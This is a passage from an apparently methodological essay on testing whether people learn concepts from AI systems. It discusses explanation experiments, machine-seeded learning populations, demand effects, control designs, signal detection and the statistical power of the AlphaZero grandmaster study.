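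| Group | Algorithm | People who used it at least once, in practice and in the test | Share of sorts, in practice and in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging first, explanations | Quick sort | 7, then 13 of 20 | 17.5%, then 23.8% |
| Merging first, no explanations | Merge sort | 2, then 9 of 20 | 2.5%, then 10.0% |
| Sorting first, explanations | Dictionary sort | 4, then 10 of 20 | 5.0%, then 13.8% |
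| Sorting first, no explanations | Insertion sort | 7, then 18 of 19 | 18.4%, then 24.3% |

The paper emphasises the rise in quick sort, which is efficient and was associated with higher scores in that group. But counts of people who used an algorithm at least once exaggerate the changes, because there were four sorting problems in practice and eight in the test. A person who uses an algorithm on a random 20% of problems has a 59% chance of using it at least once in four problems and an 83% chance in eight. The share of sorts done with each algorithm avoids this problem, and those shares changed much less.

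The merge sort figures are the most direct evidence on whether people needed the machine. In the test, people who had seen the explanations used merge sort for 2.5% of their sorts, whichever lesson came first. People who hadn't seen them used it for 10.0% if they had learned merging first and 5.3% otherwise. These percentages are small, and between a fifth and a third of the sorts in the test didn't match any known algorithm, but they provide no evidence that the machine's explanation led people to merge sort. A few novices apparently worked it out from examples and feedback alone.

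Ai and colleagues explain the lack of benefit with the "cognitive window", an idea they had proposed after an earlier experiment with a game. An explanation helps only if it is simple enough to understand and saves people mental effort compared with solving the problem their own way. Merging two rows of up to four fruits is easy to work out, so the explanation added little.

### Finding a fault in a circuit

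Ai and colleagues later tried to teach a more general strategy. Participants saw a diagram of a circuit with exactly one faulty gate and had to choose where to test it first. Each test divides the possible faults into two groups, and its result shows which group contains the fault. The best test makes the groups as equal in size as possible, because either result then eliminates about half of the possibilities.

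They scored each choice by the information it was expected to give. If a fraction *p* of the possible faults falls in the smaller group, the expected information is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, and a test that separates one from the other seven gives 0.54 bits. Not every circuit allowed an even split, so each test's score was its information divided by that of the best test available. If the best available split was three and five, which gives 0.95 bits, a person who chose the one-and-seven split would score 0.57.

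The trial had three groups. The first studied the problems with visual feedback but no explanation. The second also received machine-written explanations. One program learned logical rules from example circuits, and language models put these rules into plain English. The third group received short explanations written by experts and based on the same rules. The design is useful because the second and third groups received the same machine-derived concept in different words.

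The researchers recruited 150 people on the platform Prolific and excluded six for being very slow, which left groups of 40, 62 and 42. After the lessons, each person answered five problems about circuits, five about finding a clog in water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The pipes have the same structure as the circuits. Searching the list is the simplest case, where the best first step is to look in the middle.

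The preregistered tests found no significant difference between the three groups in any domain (p = .32 for circuits, .85 for pipes and .41 for lists). As in the merge sort experiment, this doesn't prove that the explanations made no difference. A simple comparison of 62 people with 40 has only about a 70% chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation.

Ratings from three language models had suggested a better outcome. For the game and merge sort, the models rated explanations from this chain of programs above the hand-crafted ones from the earlier experiments. For the circuits, they generally rated the chain's explanations above those that a language model wrote without help from the rest of the chain. But a high rating didn't guarantee that an explanation was correct. The three models gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to a circuit explanation whose method doesn't work for circuits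 in general.

The researchers checked the explanations for errors before the trial, but at least one they used seems to be wrong. According to that explanation, a certain group of gates may be faulty whatever the test shows. But according to the experiment's instructions, if the bulb stays dark when power is added at a test point, all the gates before that point must be working. This explanation, rather than the strategy or machine-generated explanations in general, may therefore be responsible for some of the failure to help.

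The length of the generated version probably didn't help. The experts explained how to choose a test in 38 words, which amount to picking the test whose smaller group is largest. The generated version uses more than 300 words and introduces a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", names a reader has to learn before reaching the same simple rule.

Ai and colleagues found signs that the experts' brevity helped some people. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first test problem, the group with expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than the self-study group (d = 1.08, p = .046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The group with generated explanations showed no such advantage.

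This result is exploratory, and there are good reasons not to rely on it. The first test problem seems to have come after the teaching, so an explanation could affect who counted as a high performer. The fraction experiment described earlier had a similar flaw because it excluded people based on a score that the AI could raise. Some benefits also appeared only when the researchers divided people by reading time or looked separately at difficult problems. A new experiment could test the idea by measuring ability before the lesson and naming the subgroup in advance.

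### Populations with and without machines

None of these self-study experiments used a concept that was new to humanity, and someone chose the examples in all of them. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) instead compared people who could learn from a machine with people who never encountered one.

Their participants moved through networks of 12 nodes joined by links. Each link added or subtracted points, and players had ten moves to score as many as possible. At first they could see only the links leading out of their starting node, and visiting another node revealed its outgoing links. The most valuable links added 400 points, but players could reach them only by first taking at least three links that each subtracted 50.

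Most people avoided the losses and looked for links worth 200 points, which could earn them at most 2,000 in ten moves. A player who took three losses and then seven links worth 400 would earn 2,650. One participant who preferred to avoid the losses wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

The researchers trained a small neural network on the same task, and it completed 20,000 practice runs in about five minutes. Human players in the first generation also had five minutes, which was enough time to practice on six networks. Early in training, the neural network also settled on avoiding losses, but it later switched to taking them.

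The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three players in the first generation of each were machines. The other 15 contained only people. In total, 1,155 people took part, 600 of them in human-only populations.

From the second generation on, players first practised alone on two networks. They then saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. For each of four networks, they watched this player's moves without any explanation, copied them and then tried the network themselves. Finally, they solved four networks alone that they had not seen before, so remembering a route could not help them. These solutions became the lessons for the next generation.

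Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. All 15 of these populations still had at least one person using the strategy in that generation, and 9 kept it to the last generation.

People in the mixed populations also scored higher. Across the four generations that learned from others, they averaged 309 more points per network. The lead was 405 points in the generation that learned directly from the machines and 229 in the last generation (95% confidence interval 72 to 407). By then, the players were copying people who had copied other people, so the benefit no longer depended on watching a machine.

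Brinkmann and colleagues also point out that everyone in the last generation of the mixed populations was a "descendant" of a machine, meaning that a chain of demonstrations led back to one. But this was also true in the six populations that had lost the strategy, so the chain shows whom people copied but not what they learned.

The players' written descriptions are more informative. Three annotators, who didn't know which population each description came from, marked those that mentioned deliberately accepting losses.

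| Later generations | Before learning from another player | After learning from another player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed populations | 2.7% | 39.8% |
| Human-only populations | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The difference in differences is about 37 percentage points. One learner advised others to "take a loss for the first three moves" and then move back and forth between two valuable points. Players knew that nobody in the next generation would read their descriptions, so they weren't simply passing on a slogan. But about 60% didn't state the strategy even after watching someone else play. Some may have copied a poor player, and others may have been able to use the strategy without describing it.

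### What a discovery rate near zero means

The usual worry about a taught group is that some of its members would have found the concept anyway. If the lesson doesn't stop anyone from finding it, the share of successes that depended on the lesson is

$$\frac{\text{success rate with the lesson}-\text{success rate without it}}{\text{success rate with the lesson}}$$

For stating the strategy, this gives (39.8 − 1.9) / 39.8, or about 95%. So nearly everyone in the mixed populations who could state the strategy could do so because their population had included machines. Suppose instead that 30% of people could have stated it unaided, and that the lesson had worked just as well for everyone else. About 57% of the learners in the mixed populations would then have stated the strategy, but only 47% of them would have needed the machines to do so.

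A group can find a concept without the machine even if few people would discover it alone. Brinkmann and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which 13% of the first generation discovered the best strategy. At that rate, about two thirds of groups of eight would include at least one person who discovered it, and the others could copy that person. A machine might help the strategy spread faster, but many groups would have found it anyway.

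A discovery rate is more direct evidence of novelty than AlphaZero's novelty filter, which compared concepts with patterns in human games. Brinkmann and colleagues gave people the same task as the machine, paid them for good scores and measured how many found the strategy. A strategy can be absent from old records because nobody needed it or wrote it down, so it's stronger evidence when hundreds of people who had a reason to look for it didn't find it.

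The best estimate of how often people find the strategy on their own comes from the 195 people in the first generation, none of whom found it. They had no earlier players to learn from, and they had six practice networks instead of two. Later human-only generations may have been less likely to discover the strategy because they spent most of their practice copying someone who avoided losses. If 1.5% of people could find the strategy under the first generation's conditions, a sample of 195 would include no discoverers only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

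The rate depends on what counts as a discovery. Brinkmann and colleagues counted people as discovering the strategy only if they averaged more than 2,000 points on the final four networks. Someone who used the strategy on only one or two of those networks could easily fall short. About 8 of the 195 people (4%) had mentioned deliberately accepting losses by the end of their session. Some of them may have had only part of the idea, for instance that one loss is sometimes worth it, without persisting through three. An experimenter should therefore decide in advance whether discovering a concept means describing it, using it once or using it reliably.

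The answer also depends on how long people search. The median participant finished the whole study in less than 14 minutes. The machine had as much practice time as the people in the first generation but completed thousands of times as many runs. Brinkmann and colleagues accept that people could find the strategy, though very rarely given their limited time and attention. Nobody knows how many would have found it in an afternoon. A claim about grandmasters would need a comparison group of grandmasters with days to study the positions, because if amateurs failed after a few minutes, that would be weak evidence of what experts can find.

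As with the disguised grandparent, the general idea of accepting short-term losses for later gains was familiar. People do this when they save money, and chess players do it when they sacrifice a piece. The participants didn't know that this game rewarded it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people learned something about the game that they wouldn't have found in the time available, but not that they acquired an idea that was new to them.

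This helps explain how the strategy could be so hard to find and yet so easy to follow. A player who tries one losing link loses 50 points and gets nothing in return, and a second loss doesn't help either. The large rewards come only after at least three losses, and most people have no reason to go that far. The one player who discovered the strategy described continuing to lose until a thicker green line appeared, which marked a larger reward. A learner who watches a successful run can see at once why the losses were worthwhile. The rule fits in a sentence and works on almost every network, partly because the researchers removed the roughly 9% of generated networks on which avoiding losses did better.

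They also had to look for a task with this combination. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard to learn and pass on. The final task lay between these extremes, so 9 out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often people can learn what machines discover. Even in this task, six populations lost a strategy that can be stated in one sentence. AlphaZero's chess concepts may be as hard to find, but the grandmasters' results suggest they are much harder to learn from a few examples.

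Brinkmann and colleagues simulated other combinations. When simulated learners copied the best performer they could see, machines helped populations keep strategies that were hard to discover but fairly easy to pass on. This benefit disappeared when learners copied someone at random. A machine's discovery therefore spreads only if people can tell it is better, which is easy when every player has a score.

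Learners in the mixed populations could see that somebody had scored far more than they had, while learners in the human-only populations almost never could. The high score alone may have encouraged some people to try unusual moves. To test this, experimenters could add a group that sees the machine's score but not its moves. If that group's discovery rate stayed near zero, the difference between the populations would be due to seeing the moves.

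## How can effort, expectation and hints be ruled out?

AlphaZero's reputation alone may encourage a grandmaster to try unusual moves, as a high score may have encouraged learners to do in the network game. A player who has heard that a superhuman machine uses new chess concepts may think for longer, imitate the machine's style, or reject moves just because they look natural. Any of these can raise the player's score on a test of those concepts, even if the player hasn't learned any of the concepts.

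### Higher scores without the concept

A *demand effect* is a change in behaviour caused by participants' beliefs about what the experimenter expects. A player who thinks the researchers hope to see bold, machine-like moves may play them. *Expectancy* is the effect of participants' beliefs about what the lesson will do for them, as when a patient feels better after a sugar pill. A player who believes an hour with AlphaZero has improved their chess may spend nine minutes on a puzzle instead of giving up after five.

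Priming doesn't depend on what people believe about the lesson or the researchers. Psychologists have failed to replicate many well-known priming effects, but those usually involved subtle cues with little connection to the behaviour. A run of surprising solutions influences how people approach the next puzzle much more directly.

The choice of puzzles makes these effects worse. Suppose a player narrows each position down to four moves, one natural and three strange, and the experimenter has picked only positions where a strange move is right. Before the lesson, the player chooses the natural move 70% of the time and otherwise picks a strange one at random, so they solve 10% of the puzzles. After the lesson, the player distrusts natural moves and chooses them only 10% of the time. Their score triples to 30%, although they still can't tell one strange move from another. In ordinary games,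 where the natural move might be right 80% of the time, the same change of habit would cut their score from 58% to 14%.

### The good subject

The classic account of demand effects is Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). He wanted to know whether hypnosis gives one person unusual control over another, so he looked for tasks that people who weren't hypnotised would refuse. His team gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. People also carried on for hours when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, but people's willingness to comply made it hard to show that hypnosis added anything.

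Orne concluded that volunteers try to be "good subjects" who help the experiment succeed. They work out its purpose from rumours, the recruitment message, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, he wrote that when people take a test twice with some treatment in between, "even the dullest college student" can tell that the researchers expect a change. The grandmaster experiment had this structure.

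Hints can also make people show less than they have learned. Orne suspected that hints influence people most when they convey the experiment's purpose without being obvious. People who fully realize what the experimenter wants may overcorrect in trying to be honest. A grandmaster who hears too much about AlphaZero's brilliance might therefore play more conservatively and hide some of what they had learned.

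Orne also describes an experiment in which everyone spent four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. For some participants, the experiment was made to look like a sensory deprivation study, with details such as a red panic button. Ten others had no button and were told they were control subjects. The researchers compared 14 measures from tests given before and after the four hours, and 13 differed in the direction they had predicted. Only 6 were significant at the lenient 10% level, but the combined result was stronger (p = .001, one-tailed). Test results can therefore depend on what people think is happening to them, and telling people they are the control group can affect the comparison.

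### How large are demand effects?

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured demand effects by causing them on purpose. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard economic tasks, such as sharing money, investing it or working for it. They told some participants that they expected people to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If these open hints are stronger than the accidental ones in an ordinary study, then people's behaviour without any hints lies between the two results.

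The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. It was close to zero for unpaid effort and reached 0.29 in the most sensitive task. In a stronger version, de Quidt and colleagues told one group "You will do us a favor" by doing more, and told the other group the same about doing less. The gap then averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06. On a chess test where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gaps would be 2.6 and 12 points, so a strong enough hint could produce as large a gain as a good lesson.

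*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, a preprint, combines 252 effects from 52 studies that openly gave participants such hints. On average, people moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), or about 4 points on the same chess test. The effects varied widely, and the prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study would fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis. A researcher therefore can't correct a chess result by subtracting 4 points.

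In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 participants the study's hypothesis. This changed what people believed the researchers were looking for, but there was no evidence that it changed their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use hints to reverse a known result. People usually overpay for small chances of winning and underpay for large ones. In a sample of 236 students, the average offer was $1.87 for a 10% chance of winning $10 and $6.33 for a 90% chance, although these chances are worth $1 and $9 on average. The researchers tried to remove this pattern by asking one group, as a favour, to offer less and another to offer more. Students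 asked to offer less still offered $1.74 for the 10% chance, and those asked to offer more offered only $6.11 for the 90% chance.

But in larger online samples, Winichakul and colleagues found that strong hints could create an apparent effect in a comparison where there should have been none. This case is more relevant to a teaching experiment, because a lesson that teaches nothing should have no effect.

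*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. That seems right for the economic experiments it considers. Simple compliance matters less in chess, because wanting to please the experimenter isn't enough to find a winning move, as it is to give away more money. But the studies reviewed mostly tested a sentence or two of instructions, and an hour of strange solutions from a famous machine might have a much larger effect, especially through priming.

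There is also little evidence from outside the laboratory, which matters because the grandmasters worked at home. *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings*, a systematic review, found only seven suitable studies, and only one was an experiment.

### Giving the control group a convincing lesson

An *active control* group studies ordinary chess for as long as the taught group studies the concept, with the same teacher, the same praise and the same number of positions. If it improves as much as the taught group, practice, attention and encouragement are enough to explain the gain.

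Researchers don't agree on what a control group should match. *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments* (Adair, Sharpe and Huynh, 1989) examined 86 studies that tried to control for Hawthorne effects, which are changes that come from taking part in a study. The control procedures varied widely, and each dealt with one of three possible distortions, such as the special attention that participants receive. A chess experiment should therefore report exactly what it matched between groups, such as the minutes of study and the teacher's comments.

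An active control can fail if people recognise it. Orne notes that patients in drug trials may realise they have the placebo when they don't get the side effects they see in others. Similarly, a player who signed up to learn from AlphaZero but receives textbook puzzles will probably guess that they are in the control group, and may then expect to improve less and try less hard.

A sham concept is harder to recognise as a control, because the sham group also studies surprising solutions from AlphaZero. If the taught group still does better, a general taste for AlphaZero's style can't explain the difference. The random positions that Schut and colleagues used as a control for their AI students may be too ordinary to work as a sham for people. The experimenter could instead choose positions on which the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, each from a different concept.

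The sham lesson may accidentally teach the real concept. If the taught group gains 22 points and the sham group gains 12, the concept appears to add 10 points. But if 3 of the sham group's points came from positions that happened to show the concept, it really adds 13. To help prevent this, the experimenter could check whether the real concept's vector separates AlphaZero's line from a worse one in each sham position, and discard the positions where it does.

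A sham lesson can also make the real lesson seem more effective than it is. People who spend an hour looking for a pattern that doesn't exist may become confused or discouraged, and then do worse than they would after ordinary practice. An active control group would reveal this. The experimenter could avoid the problem by teaching concept A to one group and concept B to another, then testing both groups on both concepts. Each lesson serves as the sham for the other, so nobody looks for a pattern that isn't there. This works only if the concepts are different enough that learning one doesn't help much with the other.

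### Foils and a signal-detection example

Foils test whether players know when a kind of move works or have just started to play it more often. For the 9.Bg5 puzzle, a foil could offer White the same queen trade with Black's pawn still on h7, where the trade loses. A player who has noticed only that AlphaZero often gives up its queen would get the foil wrong.

Suppose a test mixes 20 positions that call for the concept with 20 foils. Playing the concept's kind of move is a *hit* in a concept position and a *false alarm* in a foil. Before the lesson, learners A and B both have 5 hits (25%) and 2 false alarms (10%). Afterwards, both have 10 hits (50%), but A still has 2 false alarms while B has 6 (30%). A test without foils would give both learners the same score.

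*Signal detection theory* separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their general readiness to respond. It assumes that each position gives the player an impression of how well the move fits, and that the player makes the move if the impression is strong enough. The impressions vary along one bell curve for concept positions and another, equally wide, for foils. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is *d′* (pronounced "d prime"):

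$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, the curve's centre, and z(10%) is −1.28.

| | Hits | False alarms | Calculation | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both learners before the lesson | 25% | 10% | −0.67 − (−1.28) | 0.61 |
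| Learner A afterwards | 50% | 10% | 0 − (−1.28) | 1.28 |
| Learner B afterwards | 50% | 30% | 0 − (−0.52) | 0.52 |

Both learners doubled their hits, but only A got better at telling the two kinds of position apart. B became more willing to play such moves in both kinds, which is what priming or a wish to please would produce. If avoiding the move in a foil counts as correct, A's correct decisions rose from 23 to 28 out of 40, and B's from 23 to 24.

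Forty positions are too few to judge one learner. With 20 positions of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for A's final d′ runs from about 0.35 to 2.2, which includes the starting value. The formula also fails at 0% and 100%, where *z* is infinite. A common correction adds half a response to each count and one to each total, so that 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21. One of the four grandmasters solved none of the 12 puzzles before the lesson, so a chess experiment would probably need this correction.

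Poor foils can produce a high d′ without any learning of the concept. If the foils come from quieter positions or a different opening, players may learn to recognise those features instead. Foils can also make players cautious. Those who realise that half of the strange moves are traps may miss the concept where it does apply. Telling everyone in advance that the test includes both kinds of position reduces this problem, and withholding the answers until the end stops people from learning during the test.

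Even good foils can't separate learning from effort. Someone who calculates for longer may find more of the machine's moves and also see why those moves fail in the foils, so d′ rises. The sham group should therefore take the same test. If d′ rises by 0.67 in the taught group and by 0.25 in the sham group, learning the concept accounts for about 0.42 of the taught group's rise. Foils also don't show whether people understand the reason for a strategy, although they detect the kind of overuse seen in the planning experiments.

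### Hiding the source and the groups

The experimenter can reduce deference to the machine by not saying where the lesson comes from. Brinkmann and colleagues did this when they let people choose whom to learn from without revealing which players were machines. A chess lesson could call AlphaZero's moves "solutions". The experimenter could measure the effect of the machine's reputation by telling only half of the players that the moves are AlphaZero's and comparing the two halves.

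Hiding the machine's role will be difficult with grandmasters, who may recognise a machine's style or know what the researchers work on. Lying about the source could make them suspicious of everything else. One of Orne's participants told him, "Psychologists always lie!" If future lessons are going to name the machine anyway, its reputation may be part of why they work, and an experiment that hides the machine would not measure that benefit.

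Giving both groups the same expectation is more honest. The experimenter tells the taught and sham groups that their positions come from AlphaZero and that the researchers expect participants to improve. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did something similar when measuring how much payment increases effort. They gave paid and unpaid participants the same hint, and the estimated effect of payment stayed within 10% of the estimate made without a hint.

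Testers can also influence the results, for example by encouraging players they know had the real lesson. Orne's hypnosis experiments show how to prevent this. The experimenter met hypnotised people and people pretending to be hypnotised in random order, without knowing which were which. In a chess experiment, the post-test should be given by someone who does not know what the player studied, or by a computer.

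Scorers who have to judge players' reasoning shouldn't know which group each player was in either. A player can reveal this by writing something like "as in the AlphaZero lesson", so an assistant can remove such remarks before scoring. To check that the scorers were blind, they can then be asked to guess which group each answer came from. If half of the answers come from each group and the scorers guess 80% correctly, they weren't really blind. Scoring against a fixed list of correct moves requires no judgement, but it gives credit for lucky guesses.

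### Paying for answers and asking about the purpose

Paying participants for correct answers means they earn less if they choose a bad move to please the experimenter. It may also even out effort if the rate is the same for both tests and all groups. Evidence on whether payment reduces demand effects is mixed. In the 2018 experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, people making choices with real money responded to hints about as much as people making hypothetical choices. But in the effort task, strong hints influenced unpaid participants about 3.5 times as much as paid ones. The stakes were small, so larger payments might work better.

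Payment doesn't correct sincere mistakes, because a player who believes that strange moves are usually right will still play them when paid for correct answers. In the AlphaZero puzzles, the answer key was AlphaZero's own choice, so payment would reward players for guessing that move even if they thought another was better. Foils help here only if the experimenter has good evidence that the concept's move is worse than another move in those positions.

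After the test, an interviewer can ask people what they thought it was about. Orne recommends starting with a very general question and asking people who say "I don't know" to guess. He warns of a "pact of ignorance", in which participants pretend not to have understood the purpose and researchers are glad to believe them, because neither wants to throw the data away. The interviewer should therefore not know how the person performed.

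In an early study, Orne found the expected effect only in people who could state the hypothesis, which suggested a demand effect. But in a teaching experiment, people who have learned the concept will be better at guessing that the experiment was about it, so a correlation between good guesses and good scores could come from demand effects or from successful teaching.

Orne's solution was to question people who hadn't taken part. The researcher shows them the materials, explains the procedure and asks what it seems designed to prove. A related method uses *simulators*, who don't receive the treatment but try to behave as if they had. A chess experimenter could tell untaught players that AlphaZero often prefers quiet moves and unusual sacrifices, and ask them to play like someone who has studied its games. If these simulators solve as many concept puzzles as the taught group and have no more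 false alarms, there is no good evidence that the lesson taught anything beyond that description. The taught players may still have learned the concept, because the simulators' results show only what hints could achieve.

The experimenter can also add a few puzzles at the end of the study, telling half of the players beforehand that people are expected to choose more unusual moves in this set, and the other half that people are expected to choose fewer. The difference in hits and false alarms between the two groups shows how easily players change their style. In the economic experiments, hints had about the same influence on people who had already done the task once as on new participants, so this check may not need a separate sample.

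### Are experts harder to influence?

Schut and colleagues plausibly argue that top players are harder to prime. A grandmaster knows enough to reject a bad sacrifice, and a few hours of puzzles add little to many years of practice. Priming is also less able to make experts consider strange moves if they already do so in every position.

But experts may notice the hints more easily. Orne expected people's understanding of an experiment to depend on their intelligence, sophistication and experience. A grandmaster probably knows AlphaZero's reputation and can guess why its developers sent a set of strange positions. The players' comments on its ideas, such as "clever" and "very nice", could reflect real insight, politeness or deference. Experts may also resist a machine's advice out of pride, which would make them seem to have learned less than they did.

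Studies of other participants don't establish how sensitive chess grandmasters are to hints. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found that experienced online workers and a more representative panel responded to hints almost equally, differing by about 0.03 standard deviations. In the representative panel, people who passed an attention check responded more strongly than those who failed it. If that holds for chess, careful grandmasters might be more sensitive to hints than careless amateurs. But familiarity with online surveys is very different from expertise in chess, and these experiments didn't test experts in their own field.

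An experiment could test this by giving grandmasters and club players the same sham lesson, then foils suited to each group's level. If false alarms rise from 10% to 25% among club players but only to 12% among grandmasters, the grandmasters are harder to prime, at least with this kind of lesson. If false alarms rise equally in both groups, expertise doesn't protect against priming, and experiments with grandmasters need the same controls as any others.

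## How many experts are needed?

Grandmasters are scarce, and control groups, foils and delayed tests take a lot of their time. The number of experts an experiment needs depends on what it is meant to show. One player can be enough to show that somebody can learn a concept, if that player solves enough puzzles to rule out luck. To show that grandmasters in general can learn it, the experimenter needs a sample of them. To show that people can learn concepts from machines, the experimenter also needs a sample of concepts, because a lesson that works for one of AlphaZero's ideas may fail for another.

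The experimenter also has to say which experts the claim is about. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* uses the psychologist Fernand Gobet's definition of an expert as someone whose results are vastly better than most of the population's. On this definition, a "super-expert" is someone who generally outperforms most grandmasters. The four champions who studied AlphaZero's concepts belong to this tiny group, so their results may not apply to ordinary grandmasters. They also weren't a random sample of the group, since at least one had worked with the researchers before.

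### What the grandmasters' scores can support

The published counts are enough to work out how strongly the experiment supports each kind of claim. The figures below are calculated from those counts unless the text attributes them to the paper.

The narrowest claim is that these four players did better on these puzzles the second time. Together they got 13 of 52 right the first time and 24 of 51 the second, a rise of 22 percentage points. If all 103 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would be 4 to 40 points.

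The random split of the puzzles provides another check. If nothing had changed between the phases, each player would have solved the same puzzles in either phase, and only the luck of the split could have produced a gain. That luck would put 24 or more solved puzzles in Phase 3 about 2% of the time. (This calculation pools each player's puzzles across concepts.) Something probably did change, but it could have been practice or priming instead of the concepts.

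Each player's result is much weaker on its own. A random split would produce the first player's rise from 0 to 5 out of 12 in 1.9% of cases. For the other three players, the figures are 21%, 33% and 44%. Even the first result is less impressive than it looks, because any of the four players could have been lucky.

For a claim about similar grandmasters, each person's gain counts as one observation. The four gains average 23.1 points and have a standard deviation of 13.9, which gives a 95% interval of

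$$23.1 \pm 3.18\times\frac{13.9}{\sqrt{4}}$$

or roughly 1 to 45 points. The multiplier is 3.18, not the usual 1.96, because four gains give only a rough idea of how much players differ. The result also depends on a single puzzle. With a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, as the paper prints it, the interval would run from −1 to 46 and include zero.

This interval assumes that gains follow a bell curve, which four people are too few to check. A *sign-flip test* avoids that assumption. If the players had no general tendency to improve, each gain could just as easily have been a loss of the same size. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the four gains, and only the all-positive one gives an average as high as the observed one. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/16, or 0.06, and the two-sided value is 1/8. No result from four players could have passed the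 usual 5% threshold on this test. Five players would be enough for a one-sided test and six for a two-sided one, if they all improved.

For a claim about concepts, each of the thirteen concepts is one observation. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, tied for three and fell for two, with a total gain of 11 puzzles. The least variable set of changes that fits these results is five rises of two puzzles, three rises of one, three ties and two falls of one. Its standard deviation is 1.14, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.14/√13, or 0.32. Any other set that fits would give a larger one. The paper's main text doesn't explain where 0.12 comes from, so the researchers may have used a different method.

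With a standard error of 0.32, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles. That still excludes zero, but the calculation assumes the concepts are independent, and each player studied three or four of them. A simpler test counts only the direction of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises 5.5% of the time (11% for a two-sided test).

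Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts. Schut and colleagues say the results suggest that people could learn most of the concepts, but eight rises don't show this. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, luck alone would produce rises on four or five of the thirteen concepts if players had a 36% chance of solving each puzzle in both phases. In their conclusion, Schut and colleagues say more cautiously that drawing statistical conclusions requires a larger study.

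### Getting more from four experts

Having only four people seriously limits an experiment when each contributes just one gain. The experimenter can learn much more from the same four by teaching each player only a random half of the concepts.

Suppose each player is tested on concepts A, B, C and D, and a computer randomly chooses one of the six possible pairs to teach. One player is taught A and B, and afterwards solves 2 more puzzles on A, 1 more on B, and no more on C or D. The average gain is 1.5 puzzles higher for the taught concepts than for the untaught ones. If the lesson had no effect, the player's gains would have been the same whichever pair the computer had chosen, so the experimenter can calculate what this difference would have been for every other pair.

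| Pair labelled "taught" | Average gain on the pair | Average gain on the other two | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B (the real choice) | 1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| A and C, or A and D | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| B and C, or B and D | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C and D | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

For one player, one of the six possible pairs gives a lead as large as the real one. With four players there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible assignments. If each player's taught pair beats every other pair, the one-sided p-value is 1/1,296, or about 0.0008. This is an *exact test*, because its probabilities come from the experimenter's random choices and don't depend on scores following a bell curve or on how the players were recruited.

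A significant result would show that the teaching made a difference for at least some of these players, but not that other grandmasters would benefit.

A test can allow very small p-values and still be unlikely to detect a real effect. *Statistical power* is the chance that an experiment will give a significant result if the effect is real. With four puzzles per concept, four players make 32 attempts on taught concepts and 32 on untaught ones. If the true success rates were 47% and 25%, this experiment would have about 47% power in a two-sided test. If practice had raised the untaught rate to 37%, the power would be only about 13%.

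### How many puzzles?

Detecting a rise from 25% to 47% with 80% power takes about 74 independent puzzles in each phase, according to the standard formula for comparing two percentages. The grandmasters attempted about 52.

But if some of the rise from pre-test to post-test comes from practice, the effect of the teaching is smaller than the rise, and halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed to detect it. If practice and priming alone would have brought the players to 37%, the experimenter has to detect the difference between 37% and 47%, which takes about 381 attempts on taught concepts and another 381 on untaught ones.

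Planning a new experiment around the 22-point rise in the old one is also risky. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* explains that small studies that detect a true effect usually overestimate it. Suppose the grandmasters' true rise had been 10 points, from 25% to 35%. With 52 puzzles in each phase, a measured rise would have to reach about 18 points to be significant. Most such experiments would find no significant effect, and those that did would show one nearly twice its real size.

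Puzzles on the same concept also aren't independent. A player who hasn't understood a concept will probably fail to improve on any of its puzzles, so the fourth puzzle adds less information than the first. If there are *m* puzzles per concept and their results have a correlation of ρ, the required number of puzzles grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

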